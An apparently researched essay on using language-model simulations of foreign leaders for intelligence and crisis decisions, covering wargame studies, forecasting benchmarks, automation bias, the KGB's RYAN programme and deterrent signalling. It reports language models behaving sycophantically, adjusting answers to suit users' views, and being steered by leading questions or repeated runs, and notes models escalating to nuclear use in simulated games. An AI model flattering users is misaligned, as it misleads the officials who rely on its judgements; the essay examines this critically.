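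Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Khrushchev did concede in October 1962, so the simulations of Premier Beta did not reproduce the most important decision of the crisis that inspired the character.

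The rules of the game explain part of this. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side won by gaining enough. Some briefings also strongly encouraged escalation, including one that said success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. Under these conditions, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure is not the probability of nuclear use in a real crisis, since no nuclear power has used the weapons in a crisis with another. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the game's random accidents turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

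Each model in Payne's simulations played both the cautious president and the reckless premier, and Payne found that it kept its distinctive style in both roles. This fits the evidence that assigning a persona often has little effect on a model's behavior. Payne still thinks that simulations like his can become a powerful tool, but only if researchers first calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

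### Students, models and country biases

Human players are a better benchmark than other models. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with people in four crisis scenarios set in the real world: the Middle East; Taiwan and the US-China trade war; Greenland and the Arctic; and a wildfire in the United States. The human players were groups of MBA students at American universities, each playing a country or organisation. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from short menus. The models received the same reading material and menus.

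| Model | Share of choices matching the students', round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

The menus had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students' choices about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models did little or no better. Solopova and colleagues attribute the fall in matches to the scenarios becoming more complex.

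Two features of the design may also have contributed to the lower agreement in the second round. The wildfire scenario, where models and students agreed most, had only one round, so it raised only the first round's average. The students also discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the published prompt required each model to cover both rounds in a single answer, so the models could hardly have reacted to those results as the students did.

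The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and de-escalation, and they rarely reasoned as adversaries. Solopova and colleagues think this may limit how well models can represent openly power-seeking governments. The study did not test simulations of leaders, because the prompt told each model to act as a think tank analyst choosing for every government in the scenario and named no leader to imitate. The human players were MBA students, so even perfect agreement with them would have shown only that a model can predict what students do when they play a country such as China.

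Models may also treat countries differently in the same situation. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on what a given country should do in 400 scenarios written with experts' help. Swapping different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. When the choice was between force and no force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for Russia, China or India.

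The pattern was reversed for cooperation, which the models recommended to Russia, China and India most of the time, but less often than to the United States and Britain. Adding a middle option also changed the results, because the models tended to avoid extremes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was no force, but chose threats when those were also an option.

The benchmark measures what models recommend, which may differ from what they predict. A model might advise Russia against attacking its neighbour and also predict that Russia will attack. If such a model is given a Putin persona, the persona's decisions may reflect the model's own recommendations and be too mild, which was the experts' complaint about the AI Russia in the Arctic game. The models tested date from 2024 and current ones may give different recommendations, so an agency would have to repeat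 the test on whatever model it uses.

### AI forecasters against human experts

Language models that do not imitate anybody have become very good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI systems and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the estimates of several models.

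This result calls for caution because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the estimate grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

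*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market's current price, which is itself a forecast. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. A system can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the price, but an analyst asking how a leader will respond to a secret offer has no market price to use.

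Contests against live human opponents gave results similar to ForecastBench's. In 2026, an AI system won the seasonal cup on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A separate series pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won clearly in the second quarter of 2025, by about 20 points a question. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that they led by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points a question, so an agency cannot assume that a system it builds will match the best ones.

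Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he wrote that he thought they were close.

All of these scores mix politics with economics, finance and other subjects. There seems to be no published comparison of AI and expert forecasters on geopolitical questions alone, let alone on decisions by heads of government in a crisis. The questions are also mostly about whether something will happen by a given date, whereas analysts usually ask a simulated leader conditional questions, such as whether he would back down if Washington made a private concession. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and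 he lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

These results raise the standard for leader simulations, even though the same kind of model does the forecasting. When the alternative was a rushed human guess, a simulation only had to be more accurate than that. Now an agency can ask a model directly for the chance that the president will order a blockade, and can expect an estimate that rivals a good human forecaster's, at least on ordinary questions. Simulating the president is useful for forecasting only if it improves on that estimate.

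Simulations might forecast what leaders do in crises if taking on a leader's point of view brings out reasons for action that an outside observer overlooks. But a faithful imitation also repeats the leader's deceptions, such as Russia's denials in January 2022 that it planned to invade Ukraine. A model that only had to estimate the chance of an invasion could have discounted those denials and given more weight to the troops on Ukraine's border.

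No published test seems to compare a leader simulation with a plain forecast by the same model. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) has the closest design. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4o the same task with and without a persona, but the personas are ordinary survey respondents.

### What a fair test would look like

The test would begin with questions that have a date and a clear answer, such as "Will China announce a closure of any part of the Taiwan Strait to foreign shipping before 30 June?" The question writers should not help build the simulation, and they should include many cases where nothing dramatic is likely to happen. Questions should concern choices that the leader personally controls, since a simulation of the leader can't be expected to predict a mutiny or a storm. Writing enough questions used to take a lot of work, but Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues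 (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built software that wrote 1,499 questions and determined the answers several months later.

The researchers would then need a rule for turning what the simulated leader does into a probability. They could run the simulation 200 times on each question, take the share of runs in which the leader closes the strait, and correct it using an earlier batch of questions. They should set the rule in advance, because otherwise they could count a vague answer as a success whatever happened, as readers of psychological profiles have often done.

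Before any answers are known, they would seal the forecasts, the prompts, the source documents and the exact version of the model, and deposit them with an independent party. They would also put each question to several rivals.

| Rival forecast | What it would mean if the simulation did better |
|---|---|
| Base rate from earlier comparable cases | It contains information about this particular case |
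| A rule that the leader repeats his last choice | It adds something to his record |
| Human experts on the country | It could help even a well-staffed agency |
| The same model with the same documents but no persona | Playing the leader helps, beyond reading about him |
| The same model playing an unnamed leader of the same country | The description of the individual helps |

The fourth comparison is the most important and the easiest to get wrong. If the simulation receives a long file on Xi and the plain model receives only the question, the simulation may forecast better just because the file was useful. Both must receive the same file, and then the simulation is told to decide as Xi while the plain model is asked for the probability that Xi will act.

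Conditional questions need to be scored separately. A forecast of what Beijing will do if Washington sells Taiwan a certain missile can be scored only if the sale goes ahead. If the conditions are met one time in ten, researchers would need about a thousand such questions to score a hundred.

The test would need many questions. Suppose the simulation's Brier score is better than the plain forecast's by 0.01 on average, and the difference on a single question typically varies from that average by 0.1 in either direction. Researchers would need about 400 questions to be fairly sure that the advantage was not luck. They would need more if many questions concerned the same leader in the same month, because one misjudgment of that leader could worsen the forecasts on all of them.

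Researchers could easily find four hundred routine decisions, since governments vote, retaliate and sign agreements every week. Grave crises are much rarer, so researchers should report them separately and not treat accuracy on tariffs as accuracy on war. They could still learn something from lesser confrontations, such as ship collisions, border clashes and missile tests, which put leaders under some of the same pressure and happen often enough to score. Intelligence services could run this test in secret. If CIA analysts had asked their virtual presidents for dated predictions since the chatbot became available, and kept the answers, the agency would already have years of forecasts to score.

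## How leaders and analysts treat a machine's reading of an adversary

Even an accurate simulation would change a crisis only if officials acted on its forecasts. They can ignore a sound reading of an adversary or accept a bad one because a computer produced it. Researchers have evidence of both failures, but hardly any of it involves simulated leaders.

### Why leaders neglect analysis

The best evidence on neglect predates language models. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how American officials judged the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Intelligence services relied mostly on evidence about the adversary's weapons, which they knew best. Political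 leaders relied on their own theories and expectations, and on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. They could give such impressions more weight than costly signals.

Yarhi-Milo did not ask which group was right, so her study does not show that leaders do worse by trusting meetings. Llewellyn Thompson's memories of Khrushchev served Kennedy better than the CIA's September estimate. But leaders often give more weight to their memory of a conversation than to a written analysis. In a Q&A with *Princeton Alumni Weekly*, Yarhi-Milo contends that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations. In the 1980s, American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack. Documents posted by the National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research group that gets government records declassified, show that Reagan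 wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to "go face to face" with them to find out.

A simulation that leaders can talk to might get more attention than a written profile. Psychologists call information vivid if it is concrete, emotionally interesting and close at hand, and a simulated Putin who takes offence at a question is all of these. A president might remember that exchange long after forgetting a ten-page profile. If both were based on the same file, the conversation would contain no more evidence than the profile, but it would be more persuasive whether the file was right or wrong.

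There are also reasons to expect less. Leaders may value meetings because they see the other person for themselves, and they know that a chatbot is only somebody's description of him. Yarhi-Milo argues that hawkish officials tend to dismiss an adversary's reassuring acts as deception or a product of economic weakness. An official who does that to the real Xi could easily dismiss a conciliatory simulated Xi as badly built. Written profiles can also reach a president who wants them, as they reached Carter at Camp David.

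Nobody seems to have published a test of whether officials respond differently to an analysis when they get it through a conversation instead of a memo. A simple test would give one group the memo and another the conversation, then measure how far each group changes its forecasts and whether the changes make them more accurate.

### Deference to the machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries defer to advice. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to follow it when it was wrong, and the tendency levelled off among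 those who knew most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison below uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a visual guide.

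| Result | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, after adjusting for skill and background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were misled by bad advice less than half as often as the young members of the public. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group was reliably more likely to follow an AI than a human analyst, so the errors may have more to do with taking advice than with trusting machines.

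The high figures for correct advice probably overstate neglect. The number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that some people who kept their answer may have been confident in it.

A real case of neglect occurred in 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading.

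These results apply only loosely to intelligence analysts. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common, which may account for part of the difference. More importantly, a participant could look at the wings again and see that the AI was wrong, but an analyst can't check a simulation of Xi by observing his intentions directly.

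A machine's record of accuracy can make people more likely to defer to it wrongly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A leader simulation that had correctly predicted two years of trade disputes would have its users' trust going into an unusual crisis, when it would be least reliable.

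An undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* put survey participants in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. The thesis reports evidence of automation bias, but a survey cannot reproduce the fear of being wrong about a nuclear attack.

Language models add a problem of their own because they explain themselves well. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of the models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A simulated leader who gives three paragraphs of reasons for mobilising his army may therefore be more convincing than one who gives a single sentence, even though the model can produce either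 on request.

### How an analyst can steer a simulated leader

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading AI assistants of the time consistently adjusted their answers to suit the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too flattering. Developers have worked on the problem since, so current models may be less prone to it.

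Instructing the model to play a stubborn, suspicious leader should counteract some of this, but an analyst can weaken that persona without meaning to. Suppose she expects Xi to accept a quiet way out of a blockade. She asks the simulated Xi whether, given the pressure from exporters, he would welcome a private offer, which gives him a reason to agree. If he refuses, she replies that this doesn't sound like him and asks again. The model bases each answer on the whole conversation, which now includes her objection. Once the simulated Xi accepts the offer, his later answers will tend to be consistent with that, and she may take this as a sign that she understands the real Xi.

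Running the simulation repeatedly can produce the same result without any leading questions. If the simulated Xi accepts the offer in 30 per cent of runs, and the analyst runs it up to five times, stopping if he accepts, she has an 83 per cent chance of getting the answer she expected. A report that quotes only the last run would leave out the refusals.

When a tool tends to agree with its users, their opinions are also a less reliable guide to its accuracy. The players in the Snow Globe trial who said their assistants seemed accurate might have said the same of assistants that only told them what they already thought.

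An agency could reduce the problem by fixing the questions in advance and reporting every run. It could also ask a colleague who expects Xi to hold firm to question the same simulation separately. If both analysts come away convinced that they were right, the simulation's answers reflect how they asked their questions rather than how Xi would behave.

### RYAN, a computer model of American intentions

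The nearest precedent for using a computer to assess an enemy's intentions is RYAN, a programme of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service. It was designed to detect American preparations for a surprise nuclear strike, and it combined a computer index of relative power with a worldwide search for warning signs. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and American documents usually call the programme VRYAN.

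Most of what outsiders know about the index comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), which advises the White House on intelligence. The US government released it, with deletions, in 2015. According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen from military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves.

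The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result for 1984 |
| 40 | The point at which the KGB would warn that it could not guarantee Soviet security |

One of the board's sources apparently said that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks if its score on the index fell below 40. But the board found no evidence that the index was linked to military plans, and did not know how much it influenced the Politburo. The board suspected that a model that put numbers on a confusing problem appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

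The index measured strength, and the KGB's analysts linked it to intentions by assuming that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior. The computer's calculations could not test that assumption. Soviet doctrine favoured striking first when an enemy attack seemed imminent, so the analysts may have expected Americans to think the same way. The builder of a leader simulation can make the same mistake by writing into the persona that a leader will strike when cornered.

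### How the reporting fed on itself

In 1981 KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war, and made warning of an attack their first priority. In February 1983 headquarters sent its offices in NATO countries standing orders to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

Headquarters wanted officers to track the president's airborne command post, the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings, and activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has published a KGB catalogue of such indicators from November 1984. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes some of the stranger ones, including unusually full car parks, officials abruptly leaving dinners, and museums moving their collections to safety.

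None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed that an attack was near, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, but they sent in what they could find. In March 1984 the office read about a cruise missile exercise in a British newspaper and cabled the story to Moscow as top priority, "of strategic importance". It also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of warning signs, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. Such cables seldom gave their source or any context, so they tended to confirm what Moscow already feared. Moscow then asked for more reports, in what the board called "a self-reinforcing cycle".

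Blood drives happen in peacetime too, so they were almost no evidence of American plans, however many of them the officers reported. The KGB understood part of this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between the KGB and the Stasi, the East German security service whose foreign branch Wolf ran. A visiting KGB general warned that a large number of matching signs could mislead, since about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were on high alert at all times. The KGB also decided not to show its officers abroad the full list of signs, partly to avoid "boilerplate language" in their reports.

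RYAN shows that neglect and deference can occur together. The London officers privately dismissed the theory but sent reports supporting it because their superiors had asked for them. A modern intelligence service could repeat this with a leader simulation. If headquarters asked its embassies for evidence of a leader's hostility and added the replies to the file behind his simulation, the simulated leader would become more hostile, and headquarters would have a reason to ask for more evidence.

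### The 1983 war scare

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were very bad. It had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and American missiles that could reach its territory within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. The exercise had new features, including messages that moved imaginary forces through each stage of alert. Some of these features matched signs that the KGB had told its officers to look for, according to the National Security Archive.

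The advisory board found that the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies reacted on an unparalleled scale. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter, and suspended most other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible combat-ready. Some air units went on 30-minute readiness. American officers in Europe saw signs of the alert and chose not to raise their own alert level. The board thought they decided correctly, but on instinct rather than guidance. It concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger", but said it was hard to tell how worried the Soviets were. American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation.

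The National Security Archive (2015) takes the review as proof that the scare was real. Some Soviet evidence supports this. Just after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO's exercises were "becoming increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment", according to the National Security Archive (2018). He may have meant it or been making a case against NATO.

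Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. He used East German, Czechoslovak and Russian documents, whereas the usual account relies heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Miles found that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. A month earlier, the head of KGB foreign intelligence had told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about it "have yet to be taken". The services did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. Wolf's note supports this chronology. It records that the KGB set up a dedicated RYAN division in July 1984 and that its general still warned that computer projects might never work. Wolf later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". Andropov had told the Stasi's chief in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but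 "not willing to start a war".

Miles is persuasive about RYAN's part in the scare. The most damaging reports from London date from 1984, several months after the exercise, and no document shows that the programme triggered the alert. His case against any serious fear is weaker, because most KGB archives are closed and some Soviet air units did prepare for combat. The board describes a working index, which is hard to reconcile with Miles's account of an unfinished project unless the index was separate from the system meant to process the indicators. RYAN is therefore good evidence that demand for warnings can corrupt reporting, but it does little to show that a computer nearly started a war.

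### What the safeguards would catch

The advisory board worried about Soviet analysts and was just as critical of American ones, who in 1984 had twice told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. It wanted estimates on grave questions to set out every plausible explanation, with the probability of each and the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts think there is a 15 per cent chance that an adversary's fear is real. If ignoring a real fear would do 100 points of harm and toning down an exercise would do 5, ignoring the possible fear has an expected harm of 15 points, so toning down the exercise is the better choice even though the fear is probably a pretence.

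Leader simulations could help with this method. An agency could run a frightened Putin, a bluffing Putin and one worried mainly about rivals at home, and ask what each would do next. This would make it harder for analysts to forget an unwelcome explanation. They would still have to judge how likely each version is from evidence about the real Putin, since an agency can run any version as often as it likes.

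Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives in their written work. It also gives numerical ranges for words of probability, so that "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. An analyst who quoted a simulated Xi in a report would have to explain how reliable the simulation was, and without a scored record of its forecasts she would have little evidence to offer. But the standards apply to what analysts write. Applying them would not reveal that a conversation with the simulation had changed her mind before she began the report, particularly if she then found ordinary sources for her new opinion.

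The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security came closer to addressing the problem. It barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless it carried a warning to readers. The rule would apply to a report that only passed on a simulation's forecast, but not to one in which an analyst had added a paragraph of her own, because that report would no longer rest solely on AI. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, so it is uncertain how much of the framework still applies.

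By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training personnel to understand the limits of such systems and to reduce automation bias. The West Point results give some reason to think that training works, though the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. Training would help most with errors that users can learn to recognise, such as an invented treaty or an outdated fact. It would help less with plausible but wrong forecasts, because analysts seldom learn how a leader would have answered an offer that nobody made.

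In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and includes no way to verify compliance. It would rule out a system that launched weapons based on a simulation's forecast, but not RYAN, because the Politburo would have made any decision to attack. American policy since 2022 has been broader, requiring a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. An analyst who passed on a simulated leader's answers would meet that requirement even if she relied on them too heavily to have meaningful control of the system, a risk that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn of in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024).

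A complete log would help with some of the problems these rules miss. The officials in Moscow who received the cable about cruise missiles could not tell that it came from a newspaper. If an agency recorded every question put to a simulated leader, every answer it gave, even those later discarded, and the documents used to build the persona, a reviewer could trace a mistaken judgment back to the conversation where it began.

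## What happens to deterrent signals when leaders know they are being modelled

A leader who learns that a rival government has built a simulation of him can change what he says and does. It helps to look first at what happens when he doesn't know about the simulation and it is wrong.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to press a rival, for instance by sending its coastguard into waters that both countries claim. It gains 10 if the rival yields, loses 30 if the rival fights, and gets 0 if it holds back. If the chance of a fight is *p*, pressing is worth 10(1 - *p*) - 30*p* = 10 - 40*p* on average. This is positive only when *p* is below 25 per cent, so the government presses if it thinks a fight is less likely than that.

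If the true chance is 40 per cent, pressing is worth 10 - 16, or -6, and the government should hold back. But if a simulation puts that chance at 15 per cent, pressing appears to be worth +4, and the government makes a move that loses 6 on average. The opposite error, an estimate of 40 per cent when the true chance is 15, does less harm here, because the government holds back and misses an average gain of 4. An error that leaves the estimate on the same side of 25 per cent, such as an estimate of 60 when the true chance is 40, does not change the decision.

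A simulation can do harm even if its errors cancel out. Suppose a government gains 10 by pressing if its opponent backs down and loses 30 if there is a fight, so it should press only when the chance of a fight is below 25 per cent. The true chance is 30 per cent in every crisis, but the simulation reports 15 per cent in half of them and 45 per cent in the other half. These reports are right on average, but the government presses whenever the report is low, and loses 2 on average each time. If it would lose 300 in a fight instead of 30, it should press only when the chance is below about 3 per cent, and it would take a very large number of past crises to show that a simulation can distinguish a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one.

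### Two governments simulating each other

Errors are more dangerous when both sides might strike first. As in the earlier first-strike example, suppose that each government loses 100 if it waits and is attacked, nothing if it waits and is not attacked, and 60 if it strikes first. Each will then strike once it puts the chance of an attack above 60 per cent.

Each government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, such as wanting territory. Based on that risk alone, both should wait, because the expected loss is 40 from waiting and 60 from striking. But the rival might also attack out of fear, if its own estimate of the danger is above 60 per cent. That estimate comes partly from a simulation that outsiders can't see, so each government has to guess the other's. Assume that the guess could be wrong by up to 30 points either way, and that every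 value in that range is equally likely.

At first each government assumes that the rival's estimate is around 40 per cent, so it could be anything from 10 to 70. One sixth of that range lies above 60. The chance of an attack is then the original 40 per cent plus one sixth of the remaining 60, which makes 50. But the rival can do the same sum, so its estimate is now probably around 50, and each government repeats the calculation from there.

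| Round | Range for the rival's estimate | Share of the range above 60% | New estimate of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 70% | 1/6 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% to 80% | 1/3 | 60% |
| 3 | 30% to 90% | 1/2 | 70% |

In the third round both governments pass 60 per cent and strike, although neither has moved any troops. This is the multiplier effect that Schelling worried about, and here it comes from each side's guess about how the other is modelling it.

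The result depends on how precisely each government can guess the rival's estimate. If each could guess it to within 10 points instead of 30, the first range would end at 50 per cent, and the estimates would stay at 40. They would also not change if the starting figure were 30 per cent or lower. A secret simulation that outsiders cannot interpret widens the range, while one that accurately shows how frightened the rival is narrows it, so the same technology could start or stop the process.

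This is theory, and the figures are invented. Real leaders seldom follow such a chain of reasoning to its third step, and they can talk to each other directly. In the introduction to a book on how states make commitments, Reiter (2025) argues that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened, especially since 1945, and that the major Cold War crises were much less dangerous than most people believe. If he is right, governments have usually found a way to stop before the third round.

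Jervis argued that a country is especially likely to strike first if it thinks it can win now, expects little from diplomacy and believes that its military position will get worse. He suspected that these separate judgments influence each other, because a leader who is pessimistic about the future may persuade himself that he can win today. If a simulated rival turned down every offer, the leader would become more pessimistic about diplomacy and perhaps, as a result, overconfident about winning.

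### Signals, indices and what they cost

Governments try to prevent such outcomes by convincing each other that they will fight if challenged, or that they won't attack if left alone. In 1970 Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about what a leader will do, signals and indices. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile in a political science journal, he drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves in everyday life. A signal is something a leader says or does to convey a message, and it can be easy to send. An index is evidence that observers believe because it seems too hard to fake, or too much a part of the person's character. Khrushchev's broadcast demand about the missiles in Turkey was a signal, while the speed of Soviet work on the launch sites in Cuba was an index for the American analysts watching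 it.

A leader simulation blurs the difference between signals and indices. Most of its material is speeches and interviews, which are signals. But analysts who measure how often a leader says "I", or notice that his sentences have become simpler, treat these patterns as indices because they assume he reveals them unintentionally. That assumption is fair only while he doesn't know or doesn't care that they are measuring his language, since he could otherwise control his pronouns as deliberately as his threats.

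Signals are believable because they are costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and he bears that expense whatever happens next. He ties his hands by doing something that harms him only if he later fails to follow through. The usual example is a public threat, because a leader who backs down from it may face "audience costs", meaning punishment by his own public.

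In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He admitted that some real leaders do seem to bluff and that the model doesn't explain why.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ in when the leader incurs the cost and in whether it depends on what he does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds.

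| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does following through spare him the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an allied country |
| Instalment | Later | No | Guarding and staffing the base every year |
| Tied hands | Later, if he backs down | Yes | A public promise to defend the ally |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, he recovers it | Stockpiling for a campaign, at a loss unless it takes place |

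In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The other three were then no more convincing than a costless statement. Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at the same time, and that scholars who noticed only the first effect wrongly dismissed mobilisation as a signal.

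A simulation that works from text has trouble judging these signals, because a sentence reporting that a president has called up 50,000 reservists looks much like one reporting that he has promised to. Someone has to supply what the call-up cost him and, for tied-hands signals, how his public would react if he backed down. Research on autocracies suggests that their leaders face some audience costs too, but these are harder to estimate for Putin than for a British prime minister.

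How strong a signal must be to convince the other side also depends on what that side believed beforehand. Suppose a government presses a rival whenever it puts the chance of a fight below 25 per cent, and its simulation estimates that chance at 15 per cent. The rival then makes a threat. Leaders who mean to fight always make this threat, and those who do not mean to fight make it half the time. Out of 100 such rivals, all 15 who would fight make the threat, and so do about 42 of the 85 who would not. About 26 per cent of those who threaten therefore mean it, which is just enough for the government to hold back.

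If the simulation's estimate had been 5 per cent, the same threat would raise it to only about 10 per cent, and the government would press. A rival who really would fight would then need a signal that fewer than about one bluffer in six would dare to send, probably a more dangerous one such as putting troops in the way. A government that is too sure of its simulation therefore pushes a determined rival to take greater risks to be believed, and the rival may not realise how strong a signal it needs.

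Words alone can carry information. Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that making a threat is dangerous because it changes how other states see the one making it, so a state that threatens anyway reveals something about itself. In the same model, some determined states hide their resolve so that they can catch the other side unprepared, and war can follow. A simulation built from public statements would probably miss such a state, because those statements would be calm.

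### Speaking to the software

Politicians already write for several audiences, and they would also write with a rival's software in mind. A head of government's staff could run a draft speech through a commercial language model to see whether it rated the speech as hostile or conciliatory, then replace the words that raised its hostility score. This needn't be dishonest. A leader worried that foreign software would miss his warning might state it more plainly, which would benefit everybody.

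The same method also makes bluffing easier. If nine bluffers in ten could produce a threat that read exactly like a real one, only about 16 per cent of those who threatened would mean it, and the government in the example would press again. Leaders who did mean to fight would lose an easy way of saying so and would have to turn to mobilisation and other acts that demand more of them and are harder to reverse.

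A leader who knew that an adversary's software learned from his speeches could deliberately try to mislead it with false material. This would apply a tradition in Russian strategic thought that Zatsepina lists as "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent believes so that he chooses what one wants him to.

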